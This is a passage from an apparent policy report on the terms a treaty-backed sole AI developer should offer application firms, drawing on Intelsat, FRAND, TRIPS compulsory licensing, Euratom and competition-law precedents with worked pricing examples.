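Even a narrower ban would affect firms with harmless plans. The scan company might want to train a small model on the large model's answers, a technique called distillation. The small model could run on a hospital's own computers, cost less and keep working if the connection failed. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets customers use outputs to train models that sort or classify data, but only if they don't distribute those models. It also lets them customise OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning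 service. Anthropic has a similar exception for fine-tuning. None of these exceptions would let the scan company install its own model in a hospital.

A distilled model can acquire some of the large model's skill with far less computing power, so a treaty limit on training runs might not cover it. That would give the sole developer a better reason to be cautious about distillation than protecting its sales. Member states could allow distilled models for narrow tasks once a safety office had tested them. The office should be independent of the developer's sales staff, because every firm that trained its own small model would buy less from the developer.

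### Keeping a product running

Developers regularly replace their models. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets a customer leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but the customer must decide within five business days of OpenAI's notice. That right would be nearly useless to a firm with no other supplier. A regulator might also have approved the scan program with one particular model, in which case replacing the model could require new trials.

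The sole developer should keep each model available for a fixed period, perhaps three years for regulated products, and let firms test the successor alongside it for several months. Old models tie up chips that could run better models, so firms that wanted more time could pay the extra cost. The developer would still have to withdraw a model immediately if someone found a serious danger in it.

Application firms would need fixed terms as much as drug projects would. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, most later changes do not affect an order form already signed by the customer and OpenAI. This helps companies that sign a form but not those that order through a web page.

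#### Data and safety

An application firm handles other people's data as well as its own secrets. The scan company can promise hospitals only the data protection that the developer has promised it, and the developer's terms can change. Anthropic can designate some models as "Covered Models", whose inputs and outputs it may keep and review for safety, even if it had agreed not to retain that customer's data. Google keeps paid customers' prompts for a limited time to look for misuse. Such retention is reasonable for a dangerous model, but the developer should announce the rule before a firm builds on the model, because a hospital may be legally unable to accept it.

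Current contracts leave most of the responsibility for errors with the customer. Anthropic and OpenAI require customers to judge whether an answer is suitable for their purpose. Google makes customers solely responsible for what its AI agents do on their behalf. Customers know their products best, but they cannot inspect the model. A fairer division would make the developer responsible for testing the model, publishing its known weaknesses and warning every firm when a new one appears. The scan company would test its program on real scans, keep the safety filters on and report accidents so that other firms with the same problem could act.

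#### Audits

Someone would have to check that both sides complied. Anthropic's customers must answer reasonable requests for information about how they use the service. OpenAI offers customers a copy of an independent audit of its security once a year. A sole developer should also use independent auditors to check its customers, since its own staff could learn a great deal about a firm's business by inspecting it.

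The developer's own audit should cover equal treatment of firms as well as security. Two firms can pay the same price and get very different service if one has faster responses, a higher request limit or early access to the next model. An auditor with access to the system's logs could detect this, but the firm with worse service might never know.

### Suspension and appeal

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied. It believed that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the weakness was minor. *Anthropic's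 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later.

Customers could use Anthropic's other models or a competitor's in the meantime. If the scan company lost the sole developer's best model for two weeks, it might have nothing adequate to offer hospitals. It would also bear the loss itself under terms like today's. Anthropic accepts no liability for suspensions, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement excuses both sides from liability for delays that a government causes. A better contract with the developer could provide compensation, but it could not bind the government that gave the order. The treaty would therefore have to prohibit host states from shutting off a model outside an agreed procedure.

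The developer would need its own power to suspend customers. Anthropic can suspend a customer who breaks the rules, or one whose use would materially increase Anthropic's costs. A monopoly should not have the second power. OpenAI's narrower 2025 agreement allows suspension for breaches, legal requirements and security emergencies, and OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to limit an emergency suspension to what the emergency requires. If one user of an application misbehaves, OpenAI can ask the customer to close that user's account, and can close it itself if the customer does not act promptly. A sole developer should follow the same order, so that one user's misconduct does not cut off everyone else who relies on the application.

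Appeals would have to move much faster than they do now. Anthropic's customers must try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days before arbitration, and OpenAI's for 60. Anthropic lets either side seek an urgent court order. OpenAI allows this only for misuse of its services and infringement of intellectual property, so it would not help a customer who had lost access. The sole developer could give written reasons within a day and have different staff review the decision within three days. A firm that was still cut off could then go to the treaty's permanent arbitrator.

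Compensation for wrongful suspensions is harder to set. The developer could suspend firms on weak evidence at no cost to itself if it never had to pay, but having to pay for every mistake might make security staff hesitate to cut off someone who was building a weapon. One compromise would be to compensate firms for their actual losses from a central fund rather than the security team's budget, and to pay more only if the developer had acted in bad faith.

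### Licensing firms directly or through their governments

The scan company could sign its contract directly with the developer, or each member state could receive a licence and sublicense its own firms. Intelsat's system of signatories was close to the second approach. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, each state's domestic law governed its relations with the telecommunications body it had chosen. Relying on a single body was natural at the time because, as Van Siclen explains in a background note for the OECD, almost every country had a monopoly telephone operator.

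A state-run channel would have advantages for AI. A government knows its own firms, can prosecute those that lie on an application, and can offer help in the local language. The developer would deal with forty governments instead of many thousands of companies.

A government could use its sublicences to favour one national company, perhaps because it owns shares in that company or wants a firm big enough to export. Unlike a subsidy, an exclusive sublicence would cost the treasury nothing. The government could also exclude rivals without formal exclusivity, by requiring ten years' experience or a large local data centre that only one firm had. The favoured company's profits would then help it lobby against admitting a second firm. Foreign companies would be at an even greater disadvantage. The scan company from state A, for example, would need a sublicence to sell in state D, where the ministry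 might already be backing a domestic scan company.

#### What happened with Comsat

American companies that wanted Intelsat's capacity had to buy it through COMSAT, the American signatory. By the late 1990s many objected to the price. *Response to COMSAT Arguments Regarding*, a paper by COMSAT's opponents, put the company's average mark-up over Intelsat's charge for voice services at more than 100%. According to the paper, COMSAT did not dispute the figure but defended the mark-up by pointing to its costs, and then declined the regulator's invitation to provide detailed cost data.

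A mark-up is not all profit, and the paper came from one side of the argument. The regulator had also stopped controlling prices in markets that provided about 92% of COMSAT's Intelsat revenue, keeping controls only in markets it considered non-competitive, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1999). COMSAT therefore probably had limited power over most of its customers. A national gatekeeper for a sole AI developer would have much more power, because its customers would have no alternative like the undersea cables available to COMSAT's customers.

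In December 1999 the United States let users buy capacity directly from Intelsat at the same rates as signatories, according to the FCC (2000), the American communications regulator. COMSAT would still earn a return, then between 14% and 18%, on its investment in the capacity that direct customers used, according to a second Federal Register notice, from October 1999. Direct access thus took away COMSAT's control over customers without confiscating its investment.

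The new right may have changed less than its supporters hoped. Two and a half years later, WorldCom (2002), a telephone company that wanted cheaper capacity, complained to the regulator that direct access remained "painfully limited" in practice. It blamed COMSAT's continuing dominance for inflated wholesale prices. Whether or not WorldCom was right, a right to buy directly is of little use if someone else has already reserved the capacity. Member states should therefore not be able to reserve large blocks of the sole developer's computing power for their own channels.

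The two approaches could be combined. The developer would sign contracts directly with firms, while each state checked its own applicants and had perhaps thirty days to object on listed security grounds. If the state did not object, the application would go ahead. A state could also run a sales office, as long as firms could still buy directly from the developer. Customers can already buy Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, normally at Anthropic's own current rates. Requiring state sales offices to charge the developer's rates would likewise prevent them from adding a margin.

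### What a national favourite would cost

An example shows why that margin matters. Suppose demand for scan readings in one country follows P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of readings sold. Nobody buys at a price of 100, and each price cut of 1 adds one sale. Each reading costs the developer 20 to supply, and the developer's fee is the only cost to the firm that sells the readings to hospitals.

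A single seller with a cost of c per unit and a price of P earns a profit of (P − c)(100 − P). The profit is zero at a price of c, because the seller makes nothing on each unit, and at a price of 100, because nobody buys. It is highest halfway between those prices. A national favourite that paid a fee of F per unit would therefore charge (100 + F)/2 and sell (100 − F)/2 units.

The developer can work this out in advance. It earns F − 20 on each unit and (F − 20)(100 − F)/2 in total, which is highest when F is 60, halfway between 20 and 100. The favourite then charges 80, halfway between 60 and 100, and sells 20 units. Economists call this double marginalisation because two sellers in a row each add a monopoly margin.

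If the developer cuts its fee to 20, the favourite charges 60 and sells 40 units. Buyers benefit, but the favourite keeps much of the saving. If many firms sell the same product, they undercut each other until the price falls to the fee of 20, and together they sell 80 units.

| Fee | Sellers | Price | Units sold | Developer's surplus | Firms' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | One | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 |
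| 60 | Competing | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | None |
| 20 | One | 60 | 40 | None | 1,600 |
| 20 | Competing | 20 | 80 | None | None |

At a fee of 60, competition between firms would lower the price and double the developer's surplus, so even a developer that cared only about income should oppose national favourites.

The example's most important omission is the cost of development. A fee of 20 covers running the model but not the research and training that produced it. If the fees also had to raise 700 for development, a fee of 30 would be enough with competing firms, since each of the 70 units sold would contribute 10. With a favourite, the fee would have to be about 46, and the favourite would charge about 73 and sell only 27 units. Member states could instead pay for development out of taxes and keep the fee at 20, but people who rarely used the models would then subsidise those who used them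 constantly.

The example also ignores the firms' own costs. Software companies have to pay their programmers, so real prices would be higher than the developer's fee. Their products would also differ, so a company with a better product could charge more than its rivals. Computing power may be scarce too. If the developer could supply only 50 units, a fee of 20 would leave 30 units of demand unmet, and the developer would have to ration access or raise the fee to 50.

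### Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms

Competition among firms would limit their margins but not the developer's fee. Lawyers commonly use the phrase "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory", or FRAND, for the terms that a supplier must offer when others cannot avoid it. The phrase is most familiar from technical standards. A 5G phone must use many patented inventions because the 5G standard includes them, so standards bodies ask the patents' owners to promise FRAND licences.

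Roughly, fair terms contain no abusive conditions, such as having to buy unrelated patents. A reasonable price reflects the value of the invention, excluding the extra power its owner gained when everyone had to use it. Non-discriminatory terms are similar for similar firms. None of these words has an agreed precise meaning, so companies spend years in court over them.

Companies can disagree widely about price. In 2013 an American judge ruled that Microsoft owed Motorola about $1.8 million a year for certain video and Wi-Fi patents. Microsoft had estimated that Motorola's original demand would cost it $4 billion a year. In a dispute between Apple and the patent company Optis, England's High Court set a worldwide fee of $56 million in 2023, and the Court of Appeal raised it to $502 million in 2025. Companies also argue about whether to base a royalty on the price of a whole phone or only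 on the price of the chip that uses the invention.

Equal treatment causes disputes too. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held, in *Unwired Planet v Huawei*, that a FRAND promise does not oblige a patent owner to give every firm the lowest rate it has given any firm. This standard is weaker than ITER's rule for commercial fusion, and under it a competitor of the scan company could lawfully get a better deal.

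A FRAND promise would help an application firm less than it helps a phone maker. A phone maker that disputes a patent fee can often keep making phones and pay later, which puts some pressure on the patent owner to settle. The scan company would have no such leverage, because the developer could cut off its access to the model. Courts also decide what price is reasonable partly by looking at similar licences or at the alternatives that existed before the standard was adopted, and a monopoly would leave few of either.

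Competition law might not protect the firm. According to a Clinton White House paper, Intelsat's legal immunities included exemptions from antitrust law, and states might well give a sole AI developer the same. The treaty should therefore set out how to calculate the fee. The fee could cover the developer's running costs and a published contribution to development, much as regulators allow for electricity networks. A supplier that can recover all its costs has little reason to reduce them, so an outside body should review the costs every year and reject wasteful ones.

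### Intelsat's uniform charges

Intelsat's treaty had a stricter rule on equality than FRAND. Article V(d) required Intelsat to charge all applicants the same rate for a given type of use, so a poor country with little traffic paid the same rate for a telephone circuit as a rich country on a busy route.

According to Forethought, competition in developed countries forced Intelsat to lower its prices, and the ban on price discrimination extended the cuts to developing countries, where prices would otherwise have been much higher. But Forethought also lists this among the reasons developed countries stopped supporting Intelsat.

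Without competition, a ban on discrimination could have left everyone paying the same high price. In the example above, a fee of 60 for every firm in every country would comply with the ban. The rules for a sole developer would therefore need to limit the fee as well as require equal treatment. Competition from weaker permitted models might force the developer to cut prices for simple tasks such as translation, but not for the hardest scientific work.

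The words "type of use" could also create a loophole. If medicine and law were different types, the developer could charge hospitals twice as much as law firms for the same computation. The treaty should define types by what affects the cost, such as the model, the speed and the amount of computing power. It could then list a few discounts for every customer who qualifies, such as hospitals in poor countries. Intelsat's rule left no obvious room for such discounts. The resale bans in today's contracts are worth keeping because they would help stop customers from reselling discounted access or supplying somebody who had failed the security checks.

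Under Intelsat's treaty, the Assembly of Parties reviewed the general rules on charges to make sure they did not discriminate. It could also hear complaints, but only from member states, and it ordinarily met every two years. A small software company could go bankrupt waiting that long. A firm's own right to bring disputes should therefore cover unequal treatment and let it recover overpayments.

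### Whether the developer should sell applications

A rule on equal fees would not be enough if the developer also sold finished products, because it could still undercut its customers through what competition lawyers call a margin squeeze. Suppose it charges everyone a fee of 60 per unit and launches its own scan program, which costs it 20 per unit for the model and 10 for everything else. The scan company is more efficient and spends only 5 on everything else, but with the fee its total cost is 65. The developer can charge 64, make a profit of 34 on each unit and drive the more efficient company out of business.

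Member states could require the developer's product team to pay the same fee as everyone else. On paper, the team would then have costs of 70 and lose money at a price of 64, which would alert an auditor. Similarly, from 2006 Britain's BT had to run its local telephone lines through a separate division, Openreach, which supplied BT and its rivals on equal terms. However, a fee paid within an organisation does not make that organisation poorer. The developer could accept a loss in its product team because the fee had already earned it a profit.

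The sole developer could also favour its own products without changing the price. OpenAI's terms for companies that offer apps through its services let it remove any app "at any time for any reason". A sole developer with that power could remove the scan company's program on the day it launched its own. Banning the developer from selling finished products, similar to CERN's rule against competing with industry, would remove its motive to favour them.

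The pricing example also gives a reason not to impose a ban. A developer that sold directly to hospitals would add only one margin and charge 60, while the chain with a national favourite charged 80. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that their laboratory's income from selling model access might exceed what its research programmes need. By building products, the developer's engineers would also learn where their models fail in ordinary use.

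The saving disappears if several firms compete, because they would charge hospitals little more than the fee and their own costs. A ban therefore makes sense in most markets. The ban also makes the rules against national favourites more important. The exception for a basic product from a separate public body would cover markets that only one firm serves.

The ban should not cover a plain chat page where anyone can ask the model questions at the published price. Making people go through another company for this would mainly add that company's margin to the price. The page would also limit what firms could charge for products that do little more than pass questions to the model, although some of those firms would close.

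Application firms should be able to enforce the ban themselves, because governments that receive income from the developer's products might prefer to ignore a breach. By the time a firm won its case, hospitals might already depend on the developer's program. The arbitrator could then order the developer to compensate the firm and transfer the program to the separate public body, so that hospitals could keep using it.

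## When a licence can be forced

Governments can sometimes force an owner to license a patent, and this power does not depend on any AI treaty. A compulsory licence could greatly help the manufacturer in state D, which wants to make the drug firm's compound, but it would do much less for a company that the sole developer refused to serve.

### The conditions in TRIPS

Almost all European countries allow compulsory licences in their patent laws, as Cappuyns and Vanherpe note in *A Licence! And Quick!* (2024). Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must meet the conditions in Article 31 of the *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS, 2017) when they grant one. Article 31 does not list acceptable reasons for a licence, so state D could choose its own, such as a very high price. The table applies the main conditions to the manufacturer, assuming that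 the drug firm has a patent in D.

| Condition in Article 31 | Effect in the drug example |
|---|---|
| The state must consider each case on its merits | D cannot license every drug found with AI in a single decree |
| The applicant must first spend a reasonable time seeking a licence on reasonable commercial terms | The manufacturer must make the drug firm an offer, unless D faces an emergency or wants the drug for public, non-commercial use |
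| The licence may cover only its stated purpose | A licence to treat heart disease does not cover selling the compound as a pesticide |
| The licence cannot be exclusive, and the holder can transfer it only with the business that uses it | The drug firm can keep selling in D, and D can license other manufacturers |
| The supply must go mainly to the domestic market | The manufacturer can export only a minority of what it makes |
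| The owner must receive adequate payment, which takes account of the licence's economic value | The drug firm receives a royalty |
| The state must be able to end the licence if the reasons for it disappear and are unlikely to return | D can end the licence after an epidemic, but must protect the manufacturer's legitimate interests |
| A court or other independent higher authority must be able to review the licence and the payment | The drug firm can appeal in D |

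People can disagree widely about what counts as "adequate". In 2012, India licensed Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar to the local manufacturer Natco and set a royalty of 6% of sales, which an appeal board later raised to 7%. Natco charged a small fraction of Bayer's price, so the royalty on each sale was far less than the profit Bayer made on its own sales.

D would have less freedom if the invention were a computer chip. Article 31 allows compulsory licences for semiconductor technology only for public, non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive conduct. An ordinary computer maker in D therefore couldn't get a licence just because a chip designed with the sole developer's model was expensive.

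Two other rules deal with particular disputes. If a court or competition authority in D finds that the drug firm acted anti-competitively, D can ignore the conditions on prior negotiation and domestic supply, and may set a lower payment. The second rule covers inventions that build on another firm's patent. Suppose the manufacturer invents a slow-release version of the drug that it can't sell without infringing the drug firm's patent. D can license the original patent only if the new version is an "important technical advance of considerable economic significance", and the drug firm can demand a licence to the new version in return. This threshold would matter much more with AI, because a company could ask the model for hundreds of small variations on a rival's drug and use one to claim a licence.

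#### Exports

The limit on exports would be a problem for a treaty with forty members. One large factory could probably supply them all most cheaply. But if that factory were in D, it would export most of its output, which D's licence could not normally allow, even if every state granted a licence for its own market.

Article 31bis removes the limit for medicines made for eligible importing countries, mainly poorer ones that cannot make enough themselves. The exporting country sets the payment based on the licence's value to the importing country, and the patent owner is not paid again in the importing country. A separate exception lets some regional trade blocs share medicines, but at least half of a bloc's members must be among the least developed countries. A group of forty AI treaty members would probably not qualify.

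WTO members agreed on this system in 2003 and made it a permanent part of TRIPS in 2017. The only completed use seems to be a Canadian company's shipments of an HIV drug to Rwanda in 2008 and 2009. By contrast, governments have granted dozens of ordinary compulsory licences for medicines since TRIPS took effect.

#### The European Union's crisis licence

The European Union now has a faster compulsory licensing procedure for emergencies. The regulation took effect on 19 January 2026, according to Chambers' *New EU Regulation on Compulsory Licenses in Crisis or Emergency Situations*. The Brussels Times' *EU adopts new compulsory licensing rules for crisis management* explains that the European Commission can grant one licence for the whole Union if it needs patented inventions for crisis-relevant products. The Union must first have declared a crisis or emergency under its own law. The licence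 must be a last resort, limited in time and scope, and the patent's owner must be paid fairly. Member countries can still grant their own licences.

The AI treaty's members could give their council a similar power, so that a manufacturer would not need to make forty applications during an epidemic. But the council could not simply copy the Union's approach to exports. The Union is itself a WTO member and can plausibly treat its whole territory as one domestic market, whereas forty countries joined only by an AI treaty probably could not. A crisis power would also not help with an ordinary dispute over price.

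### Nuclear patents

Nuclear energy is the closest precedent for compulsory licences in a technology that governments had developed in secret. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cancelled private patents useful only for making fissionable material or nuclear weapons, with compensation for their owners. By 1954 Congress wanted companies to develop peaceful uses. According to *Incentives & Awards*, part of a 1976 patent report by the government's energy research agency, Congress feared that the few contractors with access to secret information would monopolise the new industry.

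govinfo's *Title 42* reproduces the rule that Congress adopted. The Atomic Energy Commission could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if the invention was of primary importance to atomic energy and a licence was of primary importance to the law's aims. The Commission could then use the invention and license it to others. A company could also apply for a licence without such a declaration, and the Commission had to hold a hearing within 60 days. The company had to show, among other things, that it couldn't get reasonable terms from the owner. The owner would receive a reasonable royalty but could not ask a court to stop the licensed use.

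Officials told Congress in 1959 and 1964 that the Commission had never used this power. They described it as a reserve power whose existence might prevent abuses. The Commission may have had little need for it, because by 1964 it owned about 3,300 patents and had issued more than a thousand licences to them. Congress extended the rule four times, but it covers only patents applied for before September 1979.

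*Incentives & Awards* reproduces two later applications. By 1969 Picker, a maker of medical equipment, had asked for a licence to a patent on a camera that forms images from radiation. Picker complained of a proposed royalty of $7,500 per camera, ten times what the patent's exclusive licensee paid the inventor. In about 1975 Hewlett-Packard applied for a licence to a patent on a detector used in laboratory instruments, after a court had found that the company infringed it. It is unclear whether either company got its licence.

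Neither of these inventions had much to do with reactors. The rule covered patents useful in the "utilization" of atomic energy, and the Patent Office decided that a detector containing radioactive nickel qualified. A licensing rule for inventions useful in AI could expand in the same way until it covered much of the economy. Listing the circumstances that justify forcing a licence would be safer than defining the rule by technology.

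#### Euratom's procedure

Euratom's founding treaty requires the European Commission to try first to obtain licences by agreement (*Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016, Article 14). Member governments must also tell the Commission about patent applications on nuclear subjects, so that it knows which inventions exist (Article 16).

If there is no agreement, Article 17 allows two kinds of forced licence. The Community can get one for an invention directly connected with nuclear research if it needs the invention to continue its own research or run its installations. A company can get one if the invention is essential to developing nuclear energy, the owner has failed to meet a need after being asked to, and the company can meet that need itself. For inventions that are not specifically nuclear, at least four years must have passed since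 the patent application. The owner can resist by showing a legitimate reason for the delay, such as not having had enough time.

The owner has a month to propose sending the dispute to a special Arbitration Committee. If the owner doesn't, the Commission can ask the government concerned to grant the licence. That government has four months to respond, and the Commission then has two months to take the case to the Court of Justice. The owner is entitled to "full compensation", which sounds more generous than the adequate payment in TRIPS.

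The Council did not adopt rules of procedure for the committee until December 1963, almost six years after the treaty took effect (EUR-Lex, *Regulation No 7/63/Euratom*, 1963). No published decision seems to have granted a licence under this procedure. The treaty therefore shows that governments will agree to detailed rules on forced licences, but it provides very little evidence about how well those rules work.

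A sole developer could use the Community's right to a licence against a laboratory that refused to join the project. The laboratory would have to license patents that the developer's research depended on. It could still withhold its unpatented methods, which would probably be worth more than the patents.

### March-in rights

The US government has a broader power over inventions it helped to pay for. Under the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, a university or company can keep the patent on an invention it made with federal research money. But the agency that provided the money has march-in rights, which let it require the owner to license somebody else, or grant the licence itself if the owner refuses.

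GAO's *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026) lists four grounds for using march-in rights: the owner isn't taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use; there is an unmet health or safety need; the owner isn't meeting requirements for public use set by federal regulations; or the owner has broken rules on manufacturing in the United States. GAO, the auditor that reports to Congress, found that agencies had received about a dozen march-in requests and refused them all.

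Several of those requests concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost up to $178,000 a year without insurance. The health department refused one in 2023, partly because the drug was already widely available. It also thought a licence would not be an effective way to lower the price, because the proceedings would take too long given how little time remained on the patents.

Later that year, the government published draft guidance that would let agencies consider a product's price. About 91% of the nearly 52,000 public comments supported it, but every university that commented opposed it. Agencies had not agreed on a final version by December 2025, and GAO reported no timetable for one.

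In August 2025 the Commerce Department accused Harvard of breaking the Bayh–Dole rules and said it was starting the process of licensing the university's patents to others, according to MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*. Six months later, GAO reported that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights. The Harvard case is nevertheless a warning for a treaty organisation, because the government moved to use a power during a wider conflict with one university that agencies had refused to use over drug prices.

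An AI treaty would need a different test for which inventions its members could license. The drug firm in state A was a paying customer and received no research grant, so a similar rule would cover its compound only if the treaty counted use of a publicly funded model as public support. The sole developer's records would make that use fairly easy to prove. GAO found that US agencies can struggle to link an invention to federal money because some patents disclose the support incorrectly or not at all.

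The treaty could allow a forced licence if a firm had patented a compound with the model's help and then left it unused for several years. This would discourage companies from patenting thousands of molecules just to block competitors. It would do little harm to investment, because the owner would lose only an opportunity it had chosen not to pursue. Forcing a licence to lower the price of a successful drug is much harder to justify.

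### Whether forced licences would deter investment

In 1964 Representative Bates objected to the American nuclear rule because it would give one company "the cake that somebody else made". Representative Holifield pointed out that competitors had helped to pay for the research through their taxes. Both arguments would apply to the drug firm, which would pay for its own trials but use a model that forty governments had funded. *The Folly of Compulsory Licensing* (Finnegan, 1977) raised a similar concern about energy research, that a poor patent policy could undermine the government's attempt to attract private investment.

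In the earlier example, the firm's $200 million trials had a one-in-ten chance of success and gained it $50 million on average. Suppose state D provides a tenth of the $2.5 billion that a successful drug earns before trial costs, and a forced licence replaces the firm's $250 million profit there with $50 million in royalties. The licence costs the firm $200 million if the drug succeeds, which lowers its average gain by $20 million. The firm would still run the trials if it expected forced licences in two states like D, but not in three.

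Supporters of forced licences could reply that publicly supplied AI makes discovery cheaper, so firms need less profit to recover their costs. Suppose that finding a compound worth testing costs $40 million without AI and $5 million with it. The table shows the firm's average gain from starting a project, after paying for discovery and trials.

| States that force a licence | Discovery costs $40 million | Discovery costs $5 million | Discovery costs $5 million and the chance of success doubles |
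|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $45 million | $295 million |
| One | −$10 million | $25 million | $255 million |
| Two | −$30 million | $5 million | $215 million |
| Three | −$50 million | −$15 million | $175 million |

Cheaper discovery helps only before the firm has found the compound. After that, the discovery money is already spent, so a firm that expected three licences would not run trials, whatever the compound had cost to find. A higher success rate makes a much larger difference. The reply is therefore fairly weak if AI only suggests more molecules, and strong if it can predict which ones will work in patients. These figures are invented, so they are not evidence of how firms would respond.

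The payment matters as much as the number of licences. The firm needs $2 billion from each successful drug to break even on its trials, and state D's share of that is $200 million. If D paid $200 million instead of $50 million, the licence would reduce the firm's average gain by only $5 million. If all ten such markets paid $200 million, the firm would break even. For drugs, the treaty could define adequate payment as a market's share of the break-even amount, calculated from independent figures for trial costs and typical failure rates.

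### Why a patent licence would not open the model

If the sole developer refused to serve the scan company, state A could perhaps license the developer's patents to the company, but it would still have no model to run. Article 31 of TRIPS does not cover trade secrets, and TRIPS has no other system of compulsory licences for them. Article 39 requires countries to protect trade secrets against dishonest disclosure and use.

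The debate over COVID-19 vaccines was partly about this gap. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. Other companies could then use the inventions without risking a lawsuit from Moderna, but they still lacked its manufacturing methods and help. In the same month, India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend obligations on trade secrets as well as patents. In June 2022 WTO members agreed to a much narrower decision, which mostly relaxed the conditions for using vaccine patents.

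Opponents of the original proposal argued that production was limited by the need for materials, equipment and trained staff, not by patents. Supporters could accept much of this and conclude that governments should have made companies share their methods. Early in 2022 the South African company Afrigen made a laboratory-scale version of Moderna's vaccine without Moderna's help, which showed that other scientists could reconstruct the know-how. But by then rich countries had been vaccinating people for more than a year.

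In 1970, a US Senate bill setting new limits on air pollution would have let the government order licences for patents, trade secrets and know-how that companies needed to comply. *Incentives & Awards* records an objection that it would be unworkable to make every industry disclose all its know-how, including methods it did not use commercially. The final law covered only patents, and a court could order a licence only if there was no reasonable alternative and competition might suffer without one.

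An order to share know-how can work, but it depends on the owner's cooperation. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors the technical information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. Two years later it fined Microsoft €280.5 million for providing incomplete documentation. It later fined Microsoft another €899 million, which a court reduced to €860 million, for charging too much for the information.

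With AI, full disclosure would also defeat the purpose of the monopoly. The table compares four orders that an authority might make against the sole developer.

| Order | What the scan company could do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| License the patents | Almost nothing without a model | Little, since the patents are already public |
| Disclose the training methods | Nothing lawful without permission to train | Somebody could use them to build a forbidden model |
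| Hand over the weights | Run the model, if it had enough computers | Nobody could reverse a leak |
| Process the company's scans at a fair price | Sell its program to hospitals | Misuse, which the developer could detect and stop |

Only the last order solves the company's problem without giving away the technology. The treaty should therefore create a duty to supply the service, which would be closer to an electricity company's duty to connect a factory than to a compulsory patent licence. The developer would have to provide enough computing power and keep the model running, and it could not satisfy the duty by offering a weaker model.

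### Competition law on refusal to supply

Competition law already imposes a limited duty of this kind. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company must share such a service only if refusal would eliminate all competition from the applicant and could not be objectively justified, and the applicant had no actual or potential substitute. The newspaper could use other forms of delivery, and its small circulation did not prove that a second network would be uneconomic.

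The scan company would have a stronger case because nobody else could lawfully train a comparable model. But the developer could argue that a weaker permitted model was good enough. This might be true for translating hospital leaflets but not for finding an early tumour, so the answer would depend on the use and would change as models improved.

The court made such claims easier in February 2025. Google had refused to make Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen, work with an Italian app for drivers of electric cars. The court held that a refusal like this can be illegal even if the app can survive without the platform, as long as the owner developed the platform for other companies to use. Google could refuse if access was technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security. Otherwise it had to make the app work within a reasonable time, and could charge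 for doing so.

This rule fits the sole developer well, since it would run its models largely for other companies. The security exception is also sensible, but the developer should have to identify a specific danger. Otherwise it could use "security" as an excuse to refuse any inconvenient customer.

Competition law can also be slow. In this case, the app's owner first asked Google for access in 2018, the Italian authority fined Google in 2021, and the court ruled almost four years later. Authorities can act faster with temporary orders. In December 2025, Italy ordered Meta to suspend terms that excluded rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp while it investigated those terms. American courts are much less willing than European ones to make a company deal with its competitors, so the scan company's rights could depend on where it sued.

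### Who could order the sole developer to supply

Competition authorities might have no power over an international organisation. The Court of Justice declined twice, in 1994 and 2009, to apply EU competition law to Eurocontrol, an international body for air traffic management, because the activities in question were not economic. Selling AI to thousands of companies looks much more like an economic activity, but the sole developer could still claim immunity from national courts unless the treaty waived it.

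A national government could more easily force a licence of the organisation's patents, because each patent exists under the law of the state that granted it. But it could not make a data centre in another state process a company's scans. A WTO panel couldn't help either, because it hears disputes between WTO members, and the sole developer would not be one.

Euratom's treaty is a better model because it binds the organisation itself. Under Article 12, governments, individuals and companies have a right to non-exclusive licences to Euratom's own patents if they can make effective use of the inventions. The Commission must also supply all the information needed to use them, though it can require the recipient to keep that information secret. If the parties cannot agree on terms, the Court of Justice can set them.

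This duty changes once information is classified. Under Article 24, the Community applies the strictest classification that any member state asks for, and Article 12 no longer applies in the usual way. But each state can still require a licence for its own needs or those of a company on its territory. If the sole developer's rules copied that exception, any of forty governments could demand its most sensitive training methods. A right to use restricted models on the developer's own servers would protect governments' access without this risk.

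The AI treaty could otherwise keep Article 12's structure but license a service instead of patents and information. Any firm that met the published conditions would have a right to use the models, and the treaty's permanent arbitrator would set the terms if the firm and the developer couldn't agree. Each state would also have to make its courts enforce any payment the arbitrator awarded.

Fines would be a weak way to enforce an order to supply. The member states own the sole developer, so they would be fining themselves, and the developer might pass the cost on to its customers. The treaty could instead let the council replace the managers responsible and, in an extreme case, appoint another operator to run the same models in the same data centres. This would restore the service without releasing the weights. The threat would be credible only if people outside the developer's management already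 knew how to run the models safely, so the council would need to choose a reserve operator and give it regular practice before any dispute began.

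## What past forced licensing did to innovation

The drug example uses invented figures to show how forced licences could make a firm abandon its trials. Economists have also studied real cases, using natural experiments in which an outside event opened some inventions to everyone and left similar ones alone. They then compare what happened to each group. The two largest cases involve an American telephone monopoly in 1956 and the German chemical industry after the First World War. In both, the government opened patents, whereas an application firm would need access to a running model, so whether the results apply to AI depends on what caused them.

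### The opening of Bell's patents

In the 1950s the American Telephone & Telegraph Company and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, dominated every stage of the American telephone business. Bell Laboratories did the research and Western Electric made more than 90% of the country's telecommunications equipment. Bell's operating companies bought that equipment and ran most of the lines.

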